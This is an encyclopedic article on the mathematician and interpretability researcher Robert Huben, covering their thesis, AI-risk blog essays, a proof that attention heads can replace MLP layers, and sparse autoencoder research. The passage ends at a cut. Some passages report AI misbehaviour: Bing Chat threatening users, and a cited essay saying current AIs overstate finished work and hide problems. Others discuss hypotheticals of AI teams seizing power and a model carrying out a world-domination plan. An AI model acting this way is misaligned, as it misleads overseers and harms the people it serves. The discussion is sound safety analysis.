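# Robert Huben: from mathematics to independent AI interpretability research

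## Training in mathematics and the move to writing about AI safety

Robert Huben is a mathematician who turned to interpretability, research that tries to explain in human terms what a neural network computes internally. They earned a doctorate in operator algebras in 2021, started the blog "From AI to ZI" in late 2022, and post as Robert_AIZI on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears. Researchers read Huben mainly for a proof that one of the two building blocks of language models can perform the other's computations, a co-written paper that was one of the first to apply sparse autoencoders (small networks that split a model's internal numbers into nameable pieces) to language models, and experiments on what those autoencoders miss.

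### The thesis

Huben wrote the dissertation at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln under David Pitts and Mark Brittenham. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Robert Vern Huben* entry lists it under functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces and the operators that act on them. The mathematics department's table of graduates lists Boston Fusion, a research company, beside Huben's name. This was probably Huben's first job after the doctorate, but the column mixes original and current jobs without dates, so this is uncertain.

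The thesis is about C*-algebras, which are families of operators that one can add, multiply and take limits of without leaving the family. One common way to build them starts from a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each arrow gets an operator that preserves lengths on one part of a space and sends the rest to zero, and the operators have to fit together the way the arrows do. Many different collections of operators satisfy such rules. Mathematicians usually want the most general one, which obeys the rules and has no extra relations, so that every other collection is a collapsed copy of it (a quotient). It is hard to check whether a given concrete collection is the most general one.

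A uniqueness theorem gives conditions under which a concrete copy of the algebra is the general algebra. The classic theorem for graphs has two conditions: none of the basic operators may be zero, and the algebra must have a certain symmetry, called a "gauge action". For every complex number z of absolute value 1, this symmetry multiplies the operator of each path by z raised to the length of the path.

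Path lengths here are whole numbers, but Alex Kumjian and David Pask had already extended the theorem to graphs where each path's "length" is a list of k whole numbers. In *Gauge-Invariant Uniqueness and Reductions of Ordered Groups*, Huben (2021) took lengths from the positive part P of an ordered group G, where a ≤ b means that a⁻¹b is in P. An earlier attempt by Brownlowe, Sims and Vittadello had produced a smallest algebra, which is a quotient of every sufficiently large representation, whereas the general algebra is the largest. Huben proved that the two algebras are the same if the ordered group "reduces" to an amenable one and the order and the graph meet some technical conditions.

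A reduction is an order-preserving homomorphism φ that maps each interval [1, p] one-to-one onto the interval [1, φ(p)]. One example uses the free group on two letters a and b, whose positive part consists of the words that use only a and b (no inverses). The elements between 1 and the word *abba* are its opening segments: the empty word, *a*, *ab*, *abb* and *abba*. Mapping each positive word to its length sends these five elements to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with no collisions or gaps, so word length is a reduction from the free group to the integers. Different words can have the same length (*ab* and *ba* both go to 2), but two different elements below the same word cannot.

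The example also shows why the idea is useful. A group is amenable if any bounded function on it can be given an average that doesn't change when the function is shifted. The integers are amenable, but the free group on two letters is not. Mathematicians often build groups as free products, whose elements are words alternating between members of one group and members of another. This almost always destroys amenability, and does so whenever each factor contains a copy of the integers. Huben showed that reducibility to an amenable group survives finite free products, as well as finite direct products. The theorem therefore covers non-amenable groups such as ℤ² * ℤ, an example that earlier authors had singled out. From that case Huben deduced that graphs with lengths in ℕ² * ℕ are enough to produce, up to a standard equivalence, every Kirchberg algebra that satisfies a condition known as UCT,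 a large and much-studied class. How reductions behave under other ways of building groups remained largely open.

### From AI to ZI

The evidence that this mathematician and the AI blogger are one person is good but circumstantial, as it doesn't include a statement from Huben. The blog carries the name Robert Huben. On LessWrong, the user Robert_AIZI shared experiment code from a GitHub account named RobertHuben and wrote *Explaining a Math Magic Trick*, which uses a viral calculus joke to teach functional analysis, the field of the mathematician's thesis.

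On November 1, 2023, Huben wrote that the AI safety landscape had been "totally transformed" since the blog began twelve months earlier, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the summer of 2023 Huben alternated between general essays on AI risk and the first posts on sparse autoencoders, then posted nothing there from mid-July until November. The attention-head proof and the joint paper on autoencoders both date from that September. In December Huben acknowledged the irregular writing and promised readers an account of what they had been doing instead. Later posts were fewer and mostly technical. One exception was "The Hidden Scratchpad" of April 2024, which Huben described as short, off-the-cuff and meant to build intuition.

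In the 2023 essays, Huben tends to take a loose worry about AI, define its terms, and ask readers where the definitions fail, which readers are sometimes able to show. In *Is behavioral safety "solved" in non-adversarial conditions?*, Huben (2023) suggested that two training methods might already be enough to make language models behave well in ordinary use: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which has a model correct its answers against written principles. "Behaviorally safe" meant that the model does not lie, steal, break the law or promote hatred, and tries to be helpful. "Non-adversarial" meant a typical user acting in good faith and following simple rules. "Solved" meant that failures are vanishingly rare or easy to patch.

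Huben answered yes, and said the answer came from gut feeling. The obvious counterexample was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had insulted and threatened users in February 2023, but Huben accepted a popular explanation that Microsoft had released it without RLHF. Every later case they had heard of involved someone trying to break the model, and they took the lack of other cases as evidence that there were none. They thought a yes would be a milestone but would leave much work to do, since a system that works as intended may still fail when someone gives it the wrong input.

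A reader, __RicG__, replied that the answer was obviously no. Developers had wanted RLHF to make models truthful, but models stated falsehoods so often that the failure had a name, hallucination. __RicG__ argued that calling the result aligned anyway meant redefining the goal to fit the result. Huben conceded and added a note to the post reversing its conclusion. The note said that, whether or not a hallucination counts as a lie, it puts such a burden on the user that the model is not behaviorally safe. Huben wrote that they would trust a current model to be friendly to their grandmother but would fear her learning false things from it. They attributed their mistake to having seen few hallucinations, because they knew models were unreliable and never used them where accuracy mattered.

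Another reader disputed __RicG__'s claim that hallucinations made the answer obvious. This reader argued that lying requires knowing better, and that there was no good evidence that the models knew more than they said; a confused model may be giving the best answer it can. __RicG__ answered that raters without expert knowledge reward whatever sounds believable, so training could favor false answers without any malice in the model. The two were partly arguing about the word "lie", but Huben's revised position does not depend on it, because a user who acts on a false answer is harmed whether or not the model lied. The evidence was the weaker part of the original argument, because news stories focus on spectacular failures and rarely cover everyday false answers.

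The question still applies to newer models. Redwood Research's later essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on large or difficult tasks. They do this without being attacked, so by Huben's 2023 definitions the behavior would count against answering yes.

### Teams, trajectories and forecasts

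On July 4, 2023, Huben argued that teams of AIs will probably be more capable than any single AI, however intelligent. Huben reasoned from human groups, noting that wars, companies and the eradication of smallpox all took many people, and that a hundred people are more powerful than one even if they are only ten times as powerful. Huben gave two answers to the objection that an AI might do better to spend its computing power on making itself smarter. The first was that running a model costs very little compared with training one. Huben estimated that running a copy of GPT-4 continuously for a year would cost about $4,500, while training it cost $100 million, so running 200 copies for a year would cost less than one percent as much as training. The second was that a team can make many good decisions in the time a single system takes to make a few excellent ones.

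Huben did not find this reassuring. AI organizations could still take power from humans, but the outcome might look more like a world of corporations and governments, with their usual quarrels and inefficiencies, than like rule by a single decision-making agency, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. This last claim is weaker than the rest of the argument because Huben counted many copies of one AI as a team. Copies with identical goals might cooperate so closely that the difference from a singleton would hardly matter.

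Ten days later they turned to how one model behaves over time. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Safety researchers often study the function that adds a single token, while users see the result of applying it hundreds or thousands of times. Huben proposed studying the repeated function as a dynamical system, the way a physicist studies where a moving body ends up.

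Suppose an AI has a 100-step plan for world domination and would refuse any given step 99 times in 100. If the refusals were independent, the chance of completing the plan would be 0.01 to the power 100, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Huben called that prediction "horribly naive". Taking the first unsafe step might put the model into a mode in which it takes every later one, and then the chance of completing the plan would be 1 in 100, the same as the chance of taking the first step. Per-step refusal rates are the same in both cases, so testing single responses could not distinguish them.

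Huben proposed marking some texts as safe and others as unsafe, then testing whether a model drifts from one set into the other, whether it stays there, and which inserted sentences push it across. He hoped to test the "Waluigi effect", a conjecture then popular on LessWrong that a well-behaved chatbot persona tends to collapse into its villainous opposite and remain there. One difficulty is that Huben counted a text as unsafe if unsafe behavior was likely to follow it, which builds some of the persistence into the definition before anyone has measured it.

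In March 2023 Huben had also put probabilities on where AI products would stand by the end of the year, and in December they published the results in *Rating my AI Predictions* (2023). Two of the nine probabilities were about how long it would take for a tool-using model to get permission to write and run arbitrary code, and were still unresolved. The results for the other seven are listed below, with the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) in the last column.

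| Forecast for the end of 2023 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or a successor generates images | 70% | true | 0.09 |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft announce no video handling in a production-ready language model | 90% | true | 0.01 |
| Every released model that accepts audio first turns it into text | 90% | false | 0.81 |
| Every released model that accepts images takes them in directly, without a caption | 70% | true | 0.09 |
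| Some public model uses a quick lookup tool, as Bing Chat does | 95% | true | 0.0025 |
| ChatGPT or a successor uses such a tool | 70% | true | 0.09 |
| No public product aims to spend the user's money | 90% | true | 0.01 |

The average of the last column is the Brier score, 0.1575. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. Nearly three quarters of Huben's total error comes from the audio forecast, which Google's Gemini model falsified. Huben blamed the wording. They had written "all" while thinking "most", so a single company was enough to prove them wrong.

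Huben also concluded that they had been too cautious, since everything else came true. The results are little evidence of that, because the seven probabilities add up to 5.75 expected successes and Huben had six. Only three of the forecasts were at 70%, and a well-calibrated forecaster would see three such forecasts all come true about one time in three. On the open question about code, a reader who worked at the search company You.com pointed out that its agent already wrote and ran Python inside a restricted environment. Huben replied that the word "arbitrarily" had kept them from being wrong, and admitted that they had not foreseen this middle ground.

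### Concepts for the technical work

Huben studies the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer represents each token in a text as a list of numbers, so a text of N tokens becomes a table X with N rows. The table then passes through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers.

An attention head moves information between positions. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, write it as

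h(X) = softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ) X W_OV,

where the two W's are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. The product inside the brackets scores how much each position should draw on each other position. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, after a mask has removed the positions that are off limits (in most language models, the later ones). The head then takes the weighted average of the rows of X and transforms it with W_OV.

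An MLP layer processes each position separately, using the formula f(X) = α(XV₁)V₂. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one position and applies a simple function α, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the result and adds it to the layer's output. The value that a neuron, layer or feature takes on a given input is called its activation.

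Both kinds of layer read the current table and add their results to it without overwriting what came before. The running list of numbers at each position is called the residual stream. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes the residual stream as a bottleneck between layers, so if a model uses an intermediate result later, that result should appear there, presumably as a direction in the space of possible lists. A direction meant to represent one concept is called a feature.

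A space of D dimensions can hold only D directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. For example, three features can share a flat plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, the other two each read −0.5, and a neuron that discards negative values turns those readings into zero. When two are active at once, their readings interfere, so the arrangement works only while few features are active at a time. Because features overlap, a single number in the model can also belong to several unrelated concepts, which makes individual numbers hard to interpret.

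## A proof that attention heads can replace a transformer's MLP layers

In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic could explain small transformers in detail as long as the models had no MLP layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied models made only of one or two attention layers. Attention heads suit this analysis because they are almost linear. With its softmax weights held fixed, a head only averages rows and multiplies by a matrix. Researchers can therefore multiply out the whole model into a sum of paths, each running from an input token through particular heads to a prediction, and study each path separately. The two-layer models turned out to contain "induction heads", which find an earlier copy of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

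Interpretability researchers had much less success with MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, than with attention heads. They could not fully explain the remaining third either, because many attention heads interact with the MLP layers. Huben proposed rewriting the MLP layers as attention heads, so that tools made for heads would apply to the whole model.

### How a head computes a neuron

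The construction reproduces neurons whose activation function is SiLU(x) = xσ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SiLU is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large.

It adds one extra position to the text, a "bias token" whose content never changes, and one extra coordinate to every position. This coordinate is 1 for the bias token and 0 for all real tokens, and the bias token's other coordinates are 0. A token "attends to" another if the head gives that other token a positive weight. One neuron then becomes one head, as follows:

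1. The mask lets each real token attend only to itself and to the bias token.
2. The neuron's input at a token is some weighted sum x of the numbers there. The head gives the token a score of 0 for itself and −x for the bias token.
3. Softmax exponentiates the scores, giving 1 and e⁻ˣ, and divides by their sum. The weights are σ(x) on the token itself and σ(−x) on the bias token.
4. The token contributes the value x and the bias token contributes 0, so the weighted average is xσ(x) + 0·σ(−x) = SiLU(x).
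5. The head multiplies this number by the neuron's output list and adds the result to the residual stream.

For x = 2, the scores are 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is about 1.76. For x = −2, the weights swap and the output is about −0.24, because most of the weight falls on the bias token, which contributes nothing. Without the bias token, the softmax would have only one score, the weight would always be 1, and the head would be a plain matrix multiplication.

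If v is the neuron's column of V₁ and w is its row of V₂, then W_QK has −v in its last column and zeros elsewhere, and W_OV is the product vw with a row and a column of zeros attached.

### From three layers to one

Huben's first version, on LessWrong, was clumsier. It used three attention layers for each MLP layer: one to multiply by V₁, one to apply the activation function, and one to multiply by V₂. The intermediate results needed a scratch area four times as wide as the original residual stream. In an addendum, Huben noticed that a neuron and an attention head both read the residual stream linearly, apply one nonlinear function and write back linearly, so a single head can do the work of a neuron. Huben's code agreed with ordinary MLP layers to within about 10⁻¹³ on small random matrices, but Huben had not tested how errors build up over many layers.

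In September 2023 Huben and Valerie Morris turned the idea into a paper, which they presented at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on the mathematics of machine learning. The LessWrong versions built the mask out of very large weights, which made them approximate and required an extra coordinate for every position in the text. In the paper's main theorem, the mask is part of the head's definition, so the result is exact and needs only one extra coordinate.

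| Version | Attention layers per MLP layer | Width for GPT-3 (originally 12,288) | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First LessWrong post | 3 | 63,489 | in the weights |
| LessWrong addendum | 1 | 14,337 | in the weights |
| Paper, main theorem | 1 | 12,289 | given |

Write X ⊕ [1] for the table X with the bias token's row and the extra column attached. Huben and Morris prove that for an MLP layer f with ℓ neurons and no separate bias terms there are ℓ masked heads such that

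f(X) ⊕ [0] = h₁(X ⊕ [1]) + … + h_ℓ(X ⊕ [1])

for every X. Each head has internal dimension 1, meaning that it needs only one number per position to compute its scores and one to carry its values. GPT-3's own heads use 128.

The activation function has to have the form a₁SiLU(a₂x) for some constants a₁ and a₂. Two other popular functions come close to this:

- ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, is nearly SiLU(kx)/k for large k. The error is never more than 0.2785/k.
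- GeLU, which the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models use, is nearly SiLU(1.702x)/1.702. The error is never more than 0.0203.

Raising k makes the ReLU error as small as desired, but the GeLU formula has no such parameter to adjust. An error of 0.02 is small for one neuron, but a layer adds up thousands of neurons and a model stacks dozens of layers, so the bound does not determine how far a converted GPT model would drift from the original.

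The theorem also does not cover the gated MLP layers of many newer models. In the common SwiGLU design, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies SiLU(g) by u, giving σ(g)·g·u. A head of this kind can supply σ(g) as its weight and either g or u as its value, but not the product g·u.

### Whole transformers and built-in masks

To convert a complete model, Huben and Morris ensure that after every layer, the residual stream equals the original one with the bias row and column attached. The new heads satisfy this condition by the theorem above. Huben and Morris also modify the model's original heads slightly so that real tokens ignore the bias token, and the bias token attends only to itself and writes nothing.

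Transformers use layer normalization around every layer to shift and rescale the numbers at each position to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proof requires this step to leave the added row and column unchanged, but ordinary layer normalization would change them. Before any learned rescaling, it would turn the bias token's list, a single 1 among D zeros, into √D among D copies of −1/√D. At GPT-3's width, the 1 would become about 111, and later neurons would get badly wrong scores. This is easy to fix by normalizing only the original coordinates, but the converted model is then not quite a standard transformer.

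The mask is also non-standard, because the usual one hides only later tokens. Huben and Morris show that a head's weights can instead approximate any mask to within any chosen error, if the network has some extra coordinates. A very large constant separates the permitted scores from the forbidden ones, so softmax gives the forbidden tokens almost no weight.

For GPT-2 they put this constant near 1.6 × 10⁹. This looks too low, because they bound a matrix norm by 64 but then use 8 in the calculation. Using 64 would give about 1.3 × 10¹⁰. Transformers usually divide attention scores by the square root of the head's internal dimension, which is 8 for GPT-2, so the 8 may have come from there. But 64 also looks too low as a bound, because a 1,024-by-64 matrix with entries between −1 and 1 can have a norm of 256.

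The theorem still holds, because it only needs some sufficiently large constant. These are also worst-case figures, and Huben's LessWrong code worked with a constant of 1,000 for a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. But a constant in the billions could cause rounding errors on real hardware, since standard 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1.6 × 10⁹ are 128 apart. Adding the constant to the permitted scores, as the LessWrong versions do, would round away most differences between those scores. Subtracting it from the forbidden scores instead would avoid the problem.

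### What the conversion costs and what it buys

GPT-3 has 96 heads in each attention layer and 49,152 neurons in each MLP layer, so the conversion adds 49,152 heads per layer, 512 times as many as before. Each new head stores only the two lists of numbers that its neuron already had, so storage is not a problem, but the new heads waste computation. For a text of 2,048 tokens plus the bias token, a standard implementation scores all of the roughly 4.2 million pairs of positions, and each new head uses about 4,100 of them. A program could skip the unused pairs, but it would then do much the same work as the original MLP layer.

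On LessWrong, one commenter calculated that GPT-2 Small would go from 12 heads per layer to about 3,000, and thought this ruled out using the method on real models. Another said a 250-fold increase made the result practically irrelevant, and maybe theoretically irrelevant too. Huben agreed that the method's efficiency was at the level of "interesting trivia" and saw no obvious way to reduce the number of heads, because the construction uses one for every neuron. The only use Huben could see for it at current scale was to supplement Anthropic's techniques for interpreting heads.

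Huben also speculated, with much less confidence, that MLP layers might have been hard to interpret simply because they amount to about 500 times as many heads as an attention layer. If so, tools that can handle an attention-only model with 10,000 heads should work about equally well on an ordinary transformer with 20 heads.

The number of converted heads would certainly make analysis harder, because the path method has to consider heads in one layer feeding heads in another, and two converted GPT-3 layers contain about 2.4 billion such pairs. The main obstacle, though, is probably how little each head's attention scores reveal. In an ordinary head, the scores show which tokens draw information from which others, which is often informative by itself. In a converted neuron, the only choice is between the token and a constant, so the scores contain only x, the neuron's input. Understanding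 the head still requires understanding what x stands for, and the conversion copies the weights behind x unchanged. Elhage and colleagues had written that the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons, and that they had found few. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts still does so after it becomes a head. Sparse autoencoders, which Huben turned to in the same year, address that problem directly.

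### Later work on attention-only models

In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024) studied how many associations between a text and its next token a single attention layer can store. Other researchers had already worked out how much an MLP can store, so one possible approach was to have attention heads imitate an MLP in the way Huben and Morris describe. Dana and colleagues used this construction only for comparison, measuring the resources it needs against those their own attention layer needs.

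Dana and colleagues calculate that if the heads have to learn the mask, each head needs an internal dimension of at least S + 1 for texts of S tokens, and the model's width must be at least S + 2. For GPT-3's 2,048-token texts, the internal dimension would rise from 1 to at least 2,049. The smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768 and texts of 1,024 tokens, would not be wide enough. For exact storage, heads imitating an MLP need more parameters than the attention layer that Dana and colleagues construct themselves. For approximate storage, the imitation could be competitive, but roughly speaking only when the text is short compared with the model's width.

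Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*: two attention layers with suitable linear maps can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. Their heads approximate a clipped ReLU by placing evenly spaced values along its output range and using softmax to pick the nearest one, so greater accuracy requires more values. Huben and Morris need only two options per token because the softmax curve supplies the activation function. They also aim only to copy a given MLP layer, not to determine what attention could compute in general. Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, give another conversion from MLPs to multi-head transformers. It keeps the depth and width, doubles the number of nonzero parameters and uses a fixed number of heads per block.

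These theorems do not show how well attention-only models learn. Huben expected them to be less capable than ordinary transformers, because the people building the most capable models still used MLP layers. Huben saw this lower capability as an advantage of the method, because their goal was safety. They also expected regularization, which keeps weights small during training, to break up the large weights that the LessWrong versions rely on.

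The evidence since then is mixed. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) presents a design without MLP layers and reports performance comparable to standard transformers on language and vision tasks. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, show how much depends on what one holds equal. They compared a 20-layer attention-only model of 24 million parameters with three ordinary transformers, measuring prediction error in nats, where lower is better:

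| Held equal | Size of the ordinary transformer | Its lead over the attention-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 87 million parameters | 0.47 nats |
| Training computation | 43 million parameters | 0.26 nats |
| Number of parameters | 24 million parameters | about 0.006 nats |

Huben's expectation therefore holds when the models use equal computation, but only barely when they are the same size, at least in models this small. The near-tie at equal size also depends on the training text, a synthetic collection with a lot of worked reasoning. With less training, on educational web pages, the gap at equal size was 0.04 nats. Attention-only models did worst where the preceding text helped little and they had to rely on knowledge stored in their weights.

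Ndubuaku and colleagues do not cite Huben and Morris, and their heads have no bias token. They prove that such a network, given a single token, is a linear map apart from one scaling factor per layer. A bias token would lift that restriction, because the lone token would have something else to attend to. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a model with a similar device in 2019, giving each head a set of learned "persistent vectors" that tokens could attend to. Huben and Morris point out that their construction would fit into that design with a single persistent vector shared by all heads. Huben told a LessWrong reader who raised the earlier work that Sukhbaatar's team trained a new kind of model, whereas the proof shows how to convert an existing one.

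## The joint paper on sparse autoencoders, 2023

Huben began working on sparse autoencoders by explaining another group's work. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had posted an interim report, "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders", on a way to separate a model's overlapping features. On June 16, 2023, Huben published a guide restating the report in terms of linear algebra, and thanked Logan Riggs Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, who were extending the work, for their help. Cunningham also supplied autoencoders, and Huben posted an analysis of them six days after the guide. That summer, in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, Cunningham thanked Huben, Smith, Sharkey and Aidan Ewart for their work on the project.

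In September the five released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). They discussed the research in a public chat channel run by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and invited others to join. A grant from Open Philanthropy supported Huben.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on activations collected from a language model. Its input is a list x of d numbers, such as the residual stream at one token. It turns x into a list c of feature activations, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from c:

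c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is a direction in the model's activation space, and the rows together form a "dictionary" of features. To compute each feature's activation, the encoder measures how far x points along that feature's row, adds a bias, and replaces negative results with zero. The decoder multiplies each row by its activation and sums the results. The weights are "tied", meaning that the decoder reuses the encoder's rows, so the same direction both detects a feature and represents it.

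Training adjusts M and b to minimize

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …).

The squared error measures how badly the SAE rebuilds its input, and α sets the strength of the penalty on activating features. Cunningham and colleagues keep every row at length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the rows and shrinking the activations, without activating fewer features.

The earlier example of three features in a plane, at 120° to one another, shows why an SAE needs few features to be active at once. Suppose training has found all three and the biases are zero. The dot product of any two of their unit vectors, f₁, f₂ and f₃, is −0.5.

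- If x = f₁, the activations are (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns f₁ exactly.
- If x = f₁ + f₂, the encoder reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for each active feature and −1 for f₃. The activations are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns only half of x.

If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel and x is zero.

The input f₁ + f₂ still determines its two features, since no other positive combination of at most two of the vectors gives the same result. But the encoder computes only one weighted sum per feature. To read every pair correctly, the sum for f₁ would have to be 1 on f₁ and 0 on both f₂ and f₃, which is impossible because the three vectors add up to zero. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, vectors can overlap much less, so the interference is usually milder.

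Cunningham and colleagues found that the trained biases were always negative. A negative bias works as a threshold, so that small overlaps with other features don't count as activity. It also makes the SAE underestimate features that are active. If one feature has strength 1 and the SAE gives it activation c, the loss is (1 − c)² + αc, which is smallest at c = 1 − α/2. With α = 0.1, the best activation is 0.95.

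### What Huben's two posts found

Huben's guide separated two assumptions behind the method. The first is that a model's activations are sums of features that match human concepts, and the second is that only a few features are active at a time, always with positive strength. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had tested the method on artificial data that satisfied the second assumption. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and mixed about five at a time to make some 15 million vectors. The SAE recovered the directions well for α between about 0.03 and 0.3, and for dictionaries from the true size to about eight times that size.

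Results on a real language model with 31 million parameters were less clear. Enlarging the dictionary until some of its entries never activated gave an estimate of about 100,000 features. The training loss curve weakly suggested a number closer to 32,000, and comparisons between dictionaries gave no usable estimate. Huben called the larger estimate alarming because it meant almost 400 features per dimension, and the ratio might hold in full-size models.

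Huben also disagreed with the report about what a dictionary learns when it is too small. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge expected it to learn the most common features or blends of several features. Huben noticed that, on the artificial data, a dictionary half the correct size agreed best with larger ones, and conjectured that small dictionaries learn real features in order of frequency, without blending them.

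In *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, Huben looked for a way to tell real features from spurious ones. Cunningham had supplied six dictionaries, with 256 to 8,192 features each, trained on the same 128-neuron MLP layer of a tiny transformer. For each feature in one dictionary, Huben found the most similar feature in a larger one, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). The scores formed two groups, with peaks near 1 and 0.3. Two groups had also appeared in an earlier replication of the interim report.

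A score of 0.3 is about what chance would give. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value, and the highest of 8,192 such cosines is roughly 0.33. Huben generated random dictionaries and found that their scores had nearly the same distribution as the low group. Features that scored low against one larger dictionary also tended to score low against another. More than 90% of the features in the 256-feature dictionary belonged to the high group, compared with under 25% in the 4,096-feature dictionary, although the larger dictionary still had more high-scoring features.

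Huben speculated that the high-scoring features were the real ones. The low-scoring ones might be dead, might be fitting noise, or might be meaningful features that the larger dictionary had missed, but Huben had no evidence to choose between these explanations. The post included no test of whether people could interpret the features in either group. Cunningham's interim results later gave the idea some support, because features found in several dictionaries were easier to interpret. Cunningham cautioned that these might just be the simplest and most common features, such as one for the word "a".

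### What the joint paper tested

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of two open models from EleutherAI, Pythia-70M (six layers, 512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (24 layers, 1,024 dimensions). They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activations, usually in under an hour on a single graphics processor. The dictionaries had between half and eight times as many features as the residual stream had dimensions.

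They measured interpretability with a method OpenAI had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads five passages on which a feature is strongly active and writes a description of it. GPT-3.5 then uses only the description to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten other passages, half strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For example, one feature in Pythia-70M got the description "legal terms and court case references" and a score of 0.19. Many descriptions were poor, and the first five features in the same dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

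Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 features from each dictionary with the model's own coordinates, random directions, and two standard ways of decomposing data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, while independent component analysis (ICA) finds those along which their distribution is least bell-shaped. The SAE features scored much higher than all of these in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in layer 5, the last layer, they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that later features may be harder to describe from the input text because they mainly influence the next token.

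The score can mislead when it pools strongly activating passages with random ones. In the interim results, SAE features in layer 2 of the residual stream scored no better than the model's own coordinates on the pooled passages, but scored higher on each kind separately. Some coordinates stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. A description like "numeric values" then distinguishes that passage from a random one and earns a high correlation, without predicting how the activation varies within the passage. The joint paper's main comparison also pools the two kinds of passage, so its separate check on random passages is important. Scores there were much lower, but the SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

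Dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the scores provide little evidence about whether the model stores more features than it has dimensions. They are still good evidence that sparse directions are easier to describe than the alternatives.

### Replacing features and tracing their effects

Descriptions of when a feature activates don't show that the model uses it. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. They also prepared a version of each sentence with a different name in place of Bob, such as Vanessa, and tried to make the model treat the original sentence as if it were the altered one:

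1. Run the model on the altered sentence and save the feature activations at layer 11 of Pythia-410M.
2. Run it on the original sentence up to the same layer.
3. For each chosen feature, add to the residual stream the feature's direction multiplied by the difference between the two activations.
4. Finish the run and measure how far the predictions are from those for the altered sentence.

An automated search over 50 examples chose the order in which to replace features. Getting close to the target predictions took fewer replacements and smaller changes to the residual stream with SAE features than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty (α = 0) did not have this advantage, so the advantage depended on sparsity.

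However, the sparser dictionaries could not fully reach the target, because replacing every feature leaves unchanged the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, whereas PCA leaves no such remainder. PCA is also the only method used for comparison, and it was not designed to isolate the features behind one behavior, so outperforming it is a fairly easy test.

The individual case studies are more vivid but hand-picked. One feature in Pythia-70M responded almost only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's prediction of a following "s". Other features responded to the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The group also traced a feature that predicts closing parentheses back through earlier layers by removing one feature at a time and watching what changed. They tried to find such links from the model's weights alone but found no meaningful connections.

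Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that the dictionaries missed much of the information in the model's activations. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so this is a large drop in performance. The method also worked less well on MLP layers, where many features never activated. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough to score.

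Changing α traded accuracy against sparsity smoothly, with no obvious best setting, so the results did not point to one correct dictionary. In their LessWrong summary, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the team said they had not found all the features. They also reported early work on GPT-2 in which they trained the SAE to preserve the model's predictions too. This cut the rise in perplexity to 2.6, though for a different model and layer.

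### One paper, two citations

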